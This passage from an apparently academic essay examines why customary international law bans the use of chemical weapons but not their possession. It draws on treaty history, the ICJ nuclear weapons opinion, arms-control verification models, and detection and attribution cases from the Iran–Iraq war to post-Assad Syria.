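The majority in the Nicaragua case found a customary ban on the use of force despite Baxter's paradox, which arose because nearly every state had already accepted that ban in the UN Charter. Judge Robert Jennings dissented, seeing little hope of extracting "even a scintilla of relevant 'practice'" from the few states outside the Charter. The majority was prepared to treat joining a treaty as evidence of a state's legal views. The same judges found no general limit on armaments, so the paradox probably did not prevent them from finding one.

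One explanation for why the paradox did not prevent a customary ban on using chemical weapons is that the ban was older than the treaties. Enabulele reports Thirlway's view that the paradox does not arise when a treaty writes down an existing custom. This explanation fits the ban on poison well. According to Zanders, delegates at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference adopted the article against poison and poisoned weapons without discussion. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal treated the 1907 version as binding on all states, including those that had not joined.

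It works less well for gas. Zanders describes how people in the nineteenth century came to see "poison" as natural and primitive, and asphyxiating gas as a product of modern industry, so the old prohibition gradually stopped covering gas. The delegates who met in Geneva in 1925 concluded that no global ban on chemical warfare existed. Much of the custom against gas must therefore have formed later, alongside the Geneva Protocol.

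Two features of the Protocol probably helped its ban become customary law. First, states joined slowly. Japan stayed out until 1970 and the United States until 1975, so for decades the Protocol did not bind some of the most important military powers. Second, it bound its parties only towards one another, which weakened it as a promise but helped custom develop. Pobjie notes that what parties do in relation to non-parties usually counts towards custom, because the treaty doesn't require it. A party that refrained from gassing a non-party therefore supplied evidence of custom. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban is unconditional, so its parties' restraint towards non-parties doesn't supply the same evidence.

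Baxter's paradox also applies only once a possession treaty is nearly universal. Before 1972 there was no general treaty against possessing chemical or biological weapons, so almost any state that gave them up would have provided useful evidence of a customary ban. The powers that had fought the First World War instead kept their chemical weapons programmes going. The paradox can explain why a customary ban on possession is so hard to prove today, but not why none had formed by 1972.

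### What the drafters thought they could check

Defenders of the observability explanation can accept the permissive rule and still account for it. Perhaps states left armaments to consent because nobody could check them without inspectors, which a treaty can provide for but custom cannot. If so, the permissive rule would be a result of poor observability rather than a rival explanation.

This is a claim about whether sovereignty or the difficulty of checking came first, and we can test it against the historical record. If sovereignty came first, we would expect states to have refused limits even on weapons that anyone could count, and before the question of inspection came up. If the difficulty of checking came first, we would expect governments that favoured a ban on possession in principle to have dropped it because they could not enforce it.

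The Hague conference of 1899 gives some support to the first account. Arms limits were on the formal agenda, but the 26 states present could not agree on any, even though armies and fleets were not especially secret. Zanders does not attribute the failure to inspection. The conference did adopt a declaration against using projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The American naval delegate opposed it because an untested weapon might prove decisive without causing unnecessary suffering, an objection unrelated to verification. Diplomats were therefore already treating conduct and armaments separately before they began to argue about inspecting gas factories.

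They still considered arsenals a matter of international concern. The victors of the First World War forbade Germany to possess, make or import chemical weapons. The League of Nations, founded in 1919, had a mandate to reduce armaments but not to improve the laws of war. When Colombia suggested in 1922 that the League draft a convention against chemical warfare, Norway's delegate objected that mankind could abolish war but not humanise it, and that the key was to reduce armaments.

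Problems of control came up almost as soon as the League began to discuss gas. In 1920 its military advisers reported that limiting production in peacetime would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The League Council condemned the use of gas and asked the advisers to consider how to control production effectively. The French delegate René Viviani thought it impossible to prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which he expected to be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition. Zanders adds that the advisers, all of them officers, had at best a minimal interest in restricting weapons. They probably found it convenient that a ban couldn't be enforced.

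The Washington conference is the most awkward episode for the visibility explanation. Its subcommittee on gas reported in January 1922 that nobody could prohibit, restrict or supervise research into new gases, and that the growing peacetime uses of several war gases made it impossible to restrict their manufacture. So far, this is what the explanation predicts.

But the experts thought a ban on use would also be hard to monitor. They warned that many high explosives give off gases with the same effects on people, so after the first battle each side would find men dead or injured from gas and would not know whether the enemy had broken the rule. They also thought no country could risk trusting an unscrupulous enemy to keep such an agreement. They recommended forbidding the use of gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians.

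The American delegation put forward a report calling chemical warfare "abhorrent to civilization", from an advisory committee that the president had chosen to represent prominent organisations. Root turned the report into a resolution against all use of gas in war, and the other powers agreed to it. The resulting treaty never came into force, because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it, but its wording became the core of the Geneva Protocol. The negotiators banned use even though their own experts had told them that both use and manufacture would be hard to police. Moral condemnation seems to have influenced them more than confidence that violations could be detected.

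In 1925 the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. He acknowledged that it would require distinguishing gases for war from gases for industry, and that countries that made no gas would lose the chance to buy any. The delegates could solve neither problem. The first is related to visibility but not quite the same, because an inspector could watch every barrel of chlorine leave a factory and still not know what it was for. The second is about fairness, because under an export ban a country with a large chemical industry could arm itself without limit while its smaller neighbours had nothing to retaliate with. According to Zanders, these problems led the conference to separate gas from the arms trade convention and ban its use in a protocol of its own.

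The wider disarmament talks of 1926–27 ran into the same mix of problems. Ford lists the difficulty of ensuring compliance among the reasons for their failure, along with disagreements about how to measure military power and where to set the limits. For air forces, some delegates wanted to count engine horsepower and others payload or personnel, and each preferred the measure that suited their own country.

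The best evidence for the visibility explanation comes from 1932, when the world disarmament conference asked a special committee whether preparations for chemical war could be banned and supervised. Experts from ten countries concluded that inspecting chemical factories was "conceivable in theory, but impossible in practice". Some governments already supervised products such as salt and alcohol for tax purposes, but this required officials who were always in the factory or could enter at any moment. Supervising war gases the same way would have meant inspecting practically the whole chemical industry, which would have exposed its trade secrets. A state could still have cheated by stockpiling half-finished products or hiding spare parts that would expand a factory's capacity. The committee thought preparations for biological war were impossible to prevent in practice, since every bacteriological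 laboratory contained dangerous bacteria.

The League of Nations committee was much more hopeful about proving that a weapon had been used. It knew that evidence could disappear quickly, since some gases left traces on the ground for a few hours at most. But it worked out a procedure under which, if no other commission was available, the senior foreign diplomat in the attacked country could call in neutral attachés and scientists from a list prepared in advance. The committee's experts drew nearly the same distinction as the modern explanation, and for nearly the same reason.

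Yet the committee also objected that even perfect supervision in peacetime would only delay chemical warfare. States could ban the manufacture of mustard gas, which had no known peaceful use, but any country with a chemical industry could quickly make it from common ingredients once a war began. The committee's findings can't be why the drafters of the Geneva Protocol banned only use and not possession, because the Protocol was already seven years old by 1932.

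Forty years later, states agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons without providing for inspectors. Governments were thus willing to renounce a whole class of weapons without being able to check compliance, provided that they did so by treaty. The Soviet Union joined and, as Ford notes, unlawfully kept its programme, so a defender of the visibility explanation can fairly say that this case shows what happens to a ban nobody can check.

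The general freedom to arm therefore looks older than the arguments about inspection, and poor visibility probably did not create it. Poor visibility may still have prevented an exception for gas and germs, which governments were calling uncivilised while they kept the right to make them. Public speeches can't settle that, because governments can say "we could never check" as a polite way of refusing for other reasons. Better evidence would be confidential instructions from the 1920s and 1930s in which a government told its delegates to accept a universal ban on possession if a way could be found to inspect the factories.

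## The view that military interest decides

If governments used "we could never check" as a polite excuse, they probably wanted to keep the weapons. The second rival to the observability explanation starts from that suspicion. It holds that states accept a customary limit when they lose little by it, and refuse one that would deprive them of a deterrent. An army that expects to gain little by using gas first loses little by giving up first use. But if it gave up its stock, it could not answer with gas when the enemy cheated.

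### Custom as a pattern of interests

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, the legal scholars to whom Norman and Trachtman were replying, set out the general theory in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They think that what lawyers call custom is mostly a pattern that results from states pursuing their own interests, and that a sense of legal duty adds little or nothing. They describe four ways this pattern can arise.

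Under coincidence of interest, each state does what suits it regardless of what the others do. Navies at war often left coastal fishing boats alone, perhaps simply because their warships were more useful elsewhere. Under coercion, a strong state makes a weak one comply. Under cooperation, two states in a repeated prisoner's dilemma hold back because each fears the other's retaliation. Under coordination, two states want to match each other's behaviour and don't much mind which behaviour they settle on, as when armies treat a white flag as a request to talk.

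Goldsmith and Posner doubt that cooperation works among many states, since each would have to keep track of all the others and would prefer to leave punishment to others. They argue that an apparently universal custom is usually a set of pairs of states dealing with each other, plus many states that had no reason to behave differently.

Three of the four mechanisms can be applied to gas. Many armies may have avoided it because it drifts with the wind and hinders their own troops, which is coincidence of interest. Two enemies that both have gas can cooperate by not using it. The ban on German possession after the First World War was coercion. But a general ban on possession would have required rivals to disarm together, and none of the four mechanisms makes that easy.

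However, the theory explains behaviour better than it explains law. If armies avoided gas only because it was inconvenient, the International Law Commission would call that a usage, not a custom, yet governments do treat the ban on use as law. A more modest version fits the question better: states do recognise legal duties, but their interests determine which ones they are willing to recognise.

Even the modest version can become circular, because whenever states accept a rule, someone can conclude that they had little to lose. To test it, we need evidence of military interest that doesn't come from the legal outcome, such as war plans, spending on the weapon, or what governments said when others asked them to give it up.

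### The stockpile behind the ban on first use

The reservations to the Geneva Protocol are evidence of this kind. The 37 states that reserved a right to retaliate included major military powers such as France, Britain and the Soviet Union. The usual wording released a state from the Protocol even if only its enemy's allies had used gas.

States needed stockpiles to threaten retaliation in kind, so a ban on possession would have removed the means of enforcing the ban on first use.

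The earlier formula for when compliance is worthwhile illustrates this. The invented payoffs are again 3 per period for mutual compliance and 5 for a single violation, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a 90 per cent chance of detection. If the victim has no gas and its other reprisals lower the attacker's later payoff only from 3 to 2.8, the expected loss from an attack is 0.72. That is well below the immediate gain of 2, so the ban fails even though a violation would probably be detected. If the victim has gas and retaliating with it lowers the later payoff to 1, the expected loss is 7.2 and the ban holds, although the chance of detection is the same.

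In the 1930s and 1940s, Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. President Roosevelt announced in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did. The threat of retaliation may not fully explain this pattern, since contempt for the victims may also have made Italy and Japan less inhibited.

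A threat to retaliate also works only if the enemy believes it. States that relied on gas as a deterrent therefore had a reason to let others know they had it, and by making a reservation they in effect claimed publicly that they could lawfully keep it. This openness makes ignorance a weaker explanation for why other states did not protest, although states could know that France had gas without knowing which countries had none.

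Biological weapons are hard for the interest view to explain. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because it saw little military need for them, and within a few years most governments had joined the ban on possessing them. If military value were the only obstacle to a customary ban, a ban on possessing biological weapons should have formed about as easily as a ban on using them. But the ban on possession is a treaty rule, not a customary one. Low military value does not explain this, though the Baxter paradox or the difficulty of checking may.

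### Fifty years without a nuclear attack

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the observability explanation. Several of the states that have them say so openly, because the weapons can deter other states only if those states know about them. A nuclear explosion, even a test, is very hard to hide, so everyone also knows that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If visibility were enough to turn a practice into custom, we might expect a customary ban on using these weapons and at least the beginnings of one on having them.

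In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that is not binding but carries great authority. The Court first looked for a treaty that banned the use of nuclear weapons everywhere and found none, so it turned to custom in paragraphs 64 to 73.

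The argument started from the usual test of practice and opinio juris. States that considered nuclear weapons illegal relied on the record of non-use since 1945, which they took as a sign that even the states that owned the weapons felt bound. States on the other side invoked deterrence, the policy of discouraging an attack by showing readiness to respond with nuclear weapons. They pointed out that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence if an armed attack threatened their vital security interests. They said they had not used them "merely because circumstances that might justify their use have fortunately not arisen."

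Nobody disputed that nuclear weapons had gone unused for fifty years, but states disagreed about why. The judges declined to rule on deterrence itself and noted that a number of states had practised it for most of the Cold War and still did. Because states were "profoundly divided" about whether the non-use expressed a legal conviction, the judges could not find that such a conviction existed.

The International Court of Justice then considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning with Resolution 1653 of 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It accepted that such resolutions can be evidence of opinio juris even though they aren't binding, but several of these had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The Court also noted that Resolution 1653 reached its conclusion by applying general rules of customary law to nuclear weapons.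 The Assembly could have cited a specific ban if one had existed.

Paragraph 73 describes a conflict that the judges did not resolve. A large majority of states wanted an express ban, and a sense of legal duty was starting to form, but "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" had kept a specific customary ban from emerging.

The United Nations' official summary, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), lists the votes. The judges found, by eleven to three, no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such. They agreed unanimously that the ordinary laws of war apply to these weapons, but split seven to seven on what follows from those laws. The president's casting vote decided that use would "generally" be illegal, but that the Court could not say whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's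 survival at stake.

The judges in the nuclear case had dozens of resolutions, and written statements from more than two dozen governments. The legal views in them conflicted, and the conflict followed military interests fairly closely. Defenders of the observability explanation might say that the case lacked violations, because their second step relies on breaches that prompt governments to state their legal views, and there has been no nuclear attack to protest against since 1945. This is a weak reply because governments had stated their views anyway.

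The vote on Resolution 1653 did not divide states exactly by whether they had nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union had them and voted in favor. But the Soviet Union also had the larger army in Europe, so it probably stood to lose less than the United States from a ban on using nuclear weapons. The resolution was also non-binding, so voting for it did not oblige the Soviet Union to scrap any weapons.

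### How deterrence ties use to possession

States could give up using gas and still keep stocks of it. This separation is much harder for a weapon whose main purpose is to deter. Some states told the International Court of Justice that possessing nuclear weapons was already an unlawful threat of force. The judges agreed that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. In their view, whether possession was an unlawful threat depended on whether the owner's intended use would be unlawful.

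The nuclear powers and their allies, however, argued from the possession of nuclear weapons to their use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons but recognises five nuclear-weapon states. They argued that accepting these five states' possession of the weapons meant accepting that they may use them in some circumstances.

The pattern for nuclear weapons is nearly the reverse of the one for gas. Most states have given up possessing nuclear weapons by treaty, but no specific customary ban on their use has formed. The observability explanation can't account for this by itself, because nuclear use is as visible as it could be. The interest view can, because states without the bomb had little to lose by promising not to get it, while states with the bomb would have lost their deterrent if they had accepted that they could never use it.

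Two of the dissenting judges drew opposite conclusions from this record. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* that the majority had given too little weight to the nuclear powers' practice. He pointed to fifty years of building and deploying the weapons, at great expense and with public plans to use them if necessary. He reasoned that if possession is lawful until disarmament, and if possession is most of deterrence and deterrence is most of a threat, then practice does not rule out every threat or use.

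Schwebel argued that the nuclear powers' practice, together with its partial acceptance by other states, was enough to stop a contrary opinio juris from forming. He did not think those states had agreed that nuclear weapons were lawful, because many had protested vehemently. He was unimpressed by the resolutions. The Assembly had adopted the first by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and he thought that repeating a resolution despite continuing opposition only showed how ineffective it was.

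Mohamed Shahabuddeen, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, started his analysis in 1945 instead. He thought the laws of war already prohibited effects of the kind nuclear weapons produce, though no rule named the weapons. If so, the nuclear powers needed a new custom to lift that prohibition, and opposition from so many states without the bomb was enough to prevent one from forming.

He conceded that if instead no prohibition existed in 1945, the resistance of the nuclear powers and their allies would have prevented one from developing. Each camp could block a change in the law, so whichever rule came first would survive. This partly supports the interest view, since it means that a determined group of powerful states can stop a new ban but can't necessarily free itself from an old one. It may also help explain why the ban on poison lasted, since that ban was already old when modern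 armies might have wanted an exception.

Shahabuddeen also read the Non-Proliferation Treaty differently. States regard self-defence as an inherent right, and he found it hard to believe that most of them had given up an important part of that right while letting five others keep it. He thought it more reasonable to conclude that they had never considered nuclear weapons a lawful means of self-defence.

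### The treaty the nuclear powers refused

Supporters of a ban have since turned to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, negotiated in 2017 and in force since 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The parties hope it will eventually influence the law that applies to all states, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

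In June 2021, the leaders of NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, said they accept no argument that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons "reflects or in any way contributes to" customary law (quoted in Grant 2021, *NATO Brussels Communiqué and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). The first objection they listed was that the treaty is inconsistent with nuclear deterrence. Grant, a former US arms control official who supports deterrence, adds that the treaty lacks the institutions that verify compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But nothing suggests that better verification would have changed NATO's position.

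Grant says the NATO countries are not persistent objectors, which would be exempt from a new custom, because a state can only be exempt from a rule that exists. The distinction matters to a country that has never objected and has joined no treaty. If a customary ban existed and the nuclear powers were merely exempt, that country would break the law by building a bomb. If so many important states object that no custom forms, customary law does not stop it from building one.

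This argument rests on the rule that custom requires the participation of specially affected states. Grant thinks these are the states that have nuclear weapons, and perhaps also those that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, which would add the rest of NATO, Japan and South Korea. Under either definition, the specially affected states reject the ban. Shahabuddeen had already answered a similar argument in 1996. He wrote that when a weapon could destroy all states, who is affected depends on the consequences of using it, not on who owns it, so every state is equally affected.

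Shahabuddeen's answer seems right for a ban on use, because the victim of a nuclear attack has at least as much at stake as the attacker. It is less convincing for a ban on possession, because only the owners would have to give anything up. If lawyers follow Grant, the rule gives the states with the most to lose something close to a veto. Interest would then be part of the legal test as well as a political motive behind the law.

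Grant is also sceptical about evidence from disarmament. South Africa dismantled its own bombs and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet ones before any general ban existed, for different reasons and on different terms. Both later took part in the new treaty. Many other states do without nuclear weapons because they think more of them would make the world less stable. Their restraint is often visible, but it doesn't show that they consider it a legal duty.

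The position had not changed much by late 2026. About half the world's states had signed or joined the treaty, 101 in total according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026), a statement from the campaign group ICAN. At their first review conference, which ended in New York in early December, these states pledged to challenge "the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence." *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the nuclear powers had still not joined.

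### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the observability explanation can concede all this and say that visibility is necessary for a customary ban but not sufficient, since states must also be willing to accept the ban. Nuclear weapons would then not be a counterexample, because that willingness was missing.

The concession is reasonable, but it is expensive. The table sets out how visibility and willingness compare with the law in five cases.

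| Conduct | Can other states see who complies? | Did the main military powers accept a ban? | Is there a customary ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using gas | Mostly | Yes, at first with a right to retaliate | Yes |
| Possessing gas, 1925 to 1992 | Poorly | No | No |
| Using nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No specific ban |
| Possessing nuclear weapons | Partly | No | No |
| Possessing germ weapons since 1972 | Poorly | Officially, yes | Doubtful |

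In the first four rows, willingness alone predicts the law. Possession of gas was hard to see, but the main powers also wanted to keep their gas, so better visibility might have changed nothing. Only the last row supports the visibility explanation, and the Baxter paradox could also explain that row. Five cases can't settle the matter, and a historian could dispute the judgements behind the entries. Still, anyone who calls visibility necessary has to show that it made a difference where states were otherwise willing, which is a much narrower claim than the original one.

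### When being seen is dangerous

A state can often decide how much others see, so visibility can depend on the state's interests as well as on the weapon. The two explanations may therefore compete less than they have seemed to so far. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that a government could prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access to its territory, and ask why governments so seldom do.

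Their answer is that inspections can reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base, or discover that the army is weaker than it pretends. An agreement therefore has to let a rival see enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If catching a cheat requires more access than is safe to allow, no agreement is possible.

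In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Let a be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and p the chance that the other state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k per period, and d is the discount factor. S is what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much better off the cheat would be if it became armed than if the other state punished it. Without inspections, an agreement can hold if

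d[a + p(1 − a)]S ≥ daG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the programme is discovered, and discounted because the loss comes one period later.

With invented values of d = 0.8, a = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 1, a weapon with G = 4 requires a detection chance of about 59 per cent, while one with G = 2 requires only about 9 per cent. The more a weapon is worth, the more visible it has to be, so whether possession is "too hard to see" depends on what a cheat would gain.

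Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This gives some support to the observability explanation, because it means that a weapon's value does not rule out a ban. The result assumes that both states would rather bargain than pay for an arms race. The model also covers a deal between only two states, whereas a customary ban on possession would need something similar to work among nearly two hundred, without negotiations.

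Iraq is the strongest case for this view. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes were continuing. They had little direct evidence, but they expected little because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things. Iraq's abstention was silent and unconvincing, as the observability explanation describes, but it was hard to see largely because the government had a strong interest in keeping inspectors out.

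The trade-off also helps to explain the naval limits of the 1920s. Between the wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have needed, because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The powers could agree to limit battleships because spies could count them without any government opening its dockyards to inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Vaynman has since argued in a book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to accept either light or intrusive monitoring, so a government's view of what is safe to reveal may change even if the weapon stays the same.

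Coe and Vaynman also argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none. Under a ban on possession, other states would have to see that a state has no nuclear weapons, which it can hardly ever show, even though it can easily show that it has some. Open arsenals are therefore a less decisive test of the observability explanation than they first appear. But this does not explain why no customary ban on use has followed from the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, which was plain to everyone.

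## Is use easier to detect and attribute than possession?

The observability explanation assumes that outsiders notice a gas or germ attack more readily than a hidden stock of gas or germs. The earlier examples used invented detection rates of 90 per cent for use and 20 per cent for possession. Real cases since the 1970s allow a rough check on those rates.

The answer depends largely on what outsiders have to find out. When soldiers arrive at a hospital with blisters and burning eyes, the doctors have detected that something happened. A laboratory that finds mustard gas on the soldiers' clothes has identified the weapon. Neither the doctors nor the laboratory can yet attribute the attack, because they don't know whose aircraft dropped the gas. Investigators can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, and governments sometimes tell them not to attempt attribution.

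### Gas in the Iran–Iraq war

Iran first told the United Nations on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. According to Iran's Mission to the UN (2002), Iran sent fifteen more letters before the UN sent anyone to investigate. In March 1984 the Secretary-General asked four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, to go to Iran.

Once the specialists arrived, identifying the agent took less than a week. The UN's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes how they took liquid from an unexploded bomb on 14 March. Four days later a Swedish laboratory reported that the liquid was more than 98 per cent mustard gas, and a Swiss laboratory identified the same agent the next day. The specialists also examined patients and found 32 cases with a matching pattern of injuries.

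The evidence for tabun, a nerve agent, was slightly weaker. The specialists took their sample from liquid at an infirmary, where a Revolutionary Guard told them a colleague had collected the liquid from a leaking bomb. Iranian officials said there was no time to fetch fragments of the bomb. But both laboratories found tabun, and patients from the same attack had pinpoint pupils and tremors, which are typical of nerve agent exposure.

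The four specialists concluded unanimously that aerial bombs had delivered both agents. They did not say whose bombs they were, because the Secretary-General had asked them only whether chemical weapons had been used, what type and how widely. Revolutionary Guards had told them about three Iraqi aircraft. The Spanish instructions on the bomb fuses could help identify who made the fuses, but not who dropped the bombs.

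A doctor from the same team gathered more evidence without going near the front. In April 1985, he reported that Iranian soldiers in European hospitals had been injured by mustard gas, according to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*. Unlike a stockpile, which stays where its owner puts it, wounded people can carry evidence of an attack abroad.

Another UN mission went to Iran in February 1986, and this one named the attacker. It concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*. The UN's *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1986) is dated 12 March, 28 months after Iran's first complaint. Most governments had probably identified Iraq as the attacker before then, because Iran was fighting only one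 country with an air force.

Attribution was harder at Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town where a gas attack killed thousands of people in March 1988, just after Iranian forces had entered it. Some American officials wrongly blamed Iran for at least part of the killing because they thought the bodies showed signs of cyanide, which they did not believe Iraq used as a weapon. The identification of cyanide was doubtful. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* also points out that making tabun requires cyanide, so Iraq had the ingredient, though nobody has clearly shown that it made a cyanide weapon. In 2010 an Iraqi court convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had run the campaign against the Kurds, for the attack.

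### Who gassed whom in Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. They reported on 16 September that the rockets had contained sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States had blamed the Syrian government "with high confidence" by 30 August, while Russia blamed the rebels.

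The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, also separates detection from attribution. Its Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a separate Investigation and Identification Team has been responsible for naming the perpetrators since 2018.

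After sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun on 4 April 2017, the Fact-Finding Mission took about three months to confirm the agent, and a joint UN-OPCW panel took nearly seven months to blame the Syrian government. Three attacks hit the nearby town of Ltamenah in March 2017, but a new OPCW team did not attribute them to the Syrian air force until April 2020. Part of that delay was political, because Russia had vetoed the joint panel's renewal in November 2017, and for some months no international body had the job of identifying attackers in Syria.

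Attacks can also expose a stockpile. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria to declare within 90 days where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. Syria, which had officially given up all its chemical weapons years earlier, missed the deadline.

In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found undeclared rockets of the type used at Ghouta, the UN reported after a Security Council meeting that June. The hidden stock strengthened the evidence about the attack. Russia's delegate still objected that the OPCW was trying to "assign blame" without an adequate investigation. Thirteen years after the attack, nobody seriously doubts that sarin was used, but who fired it remains politically contested.

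### Yellow rain

An accusation can also come before anyone has established that there was a weapon. In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had said that aircraft released a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found fungal toxins in a few samples.

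Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins, but they did find pollen. The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues argued that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in large swarms high above the ground. Interviewers also had not always separated what refugees saw from what they had heard, which weakened their testimony.

The United States did not withdraw the charge. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) note in *Yellow Rain* that the government included it in its first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, in 1984, and repeated it as late as 1987. Most of the evidence now points to a false alarm, although some American officials never accepted that. The refugees may well have been ill, and some may have been exposed to riot-control agents. But detecting illness did not help identify a weapon, and naming the Soviet Union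 made it harder for the American government to reconsider.

### Arsenals that stayed hidden

While the United States was pursuing the yellow rain allegations, it missed most of a real Soviet germ weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its work, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

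In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. In 1980 the United States said publicly that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists, including Meselson, found plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

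Iraq's attacks on Iran revealed that it had chemical weapons, but its biological weapons stayed hidden for about ten years. Iraq revived its biological programme in the mid-1980s and never clearly used the weapons in war. UN inspectors arrived after the Gulf War of 1991 with unusually wide powers, but Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995. By then the inspectors had discovered that it had imported nearly forty tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted producing biological agents in July, and admitted filling weapons with them after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), a study by a former inspector, examines the difficulty of inspecting a state that does not cooperate.

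American intelligence agencies then made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 they stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led teams searched for about eighteen months and found only remnants from before 1991. UN inspectors had supervised the destruction of much of Iraq's declared chemical stockpile in the early 1990s. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991, so it had poor evidence that they were gone. The agencies had also missed much of the earlier programme and were probably determined not to be fooled again.

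Syria hid weapons from inspectors who strongly suspected that they existed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stock, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction. By May 2026 the inspectors had raised 26 issues about the declaration, had resolved only seven, and still could not consider it "accurate and complete". Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others.

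OPCW inspectors made a breakthrough after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Unlike Assad, the new authorities had good reason to expose the old government's weapons. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The inspectors missed 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army was investigating.

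In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a Security Council transcript, *The situation in the Middle East* (UN, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Inspectors were still identifying suspected equipment in early November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

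### Comparing the cases

The table gives the delay before outsiders had good evidence, how sure they were of the author or owner, and what they got wrong.

| Case | Delay | Certainty about author or owner | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: Iraq against Iran | Under 5 months from first complaint | UN mission named Iraq after 28 months | None about the gas, but its extent was unclear |
| Use: Ghouta, 2013 | 26 days | United States confident in 9 days; Russia disagreed | None about the sarin |
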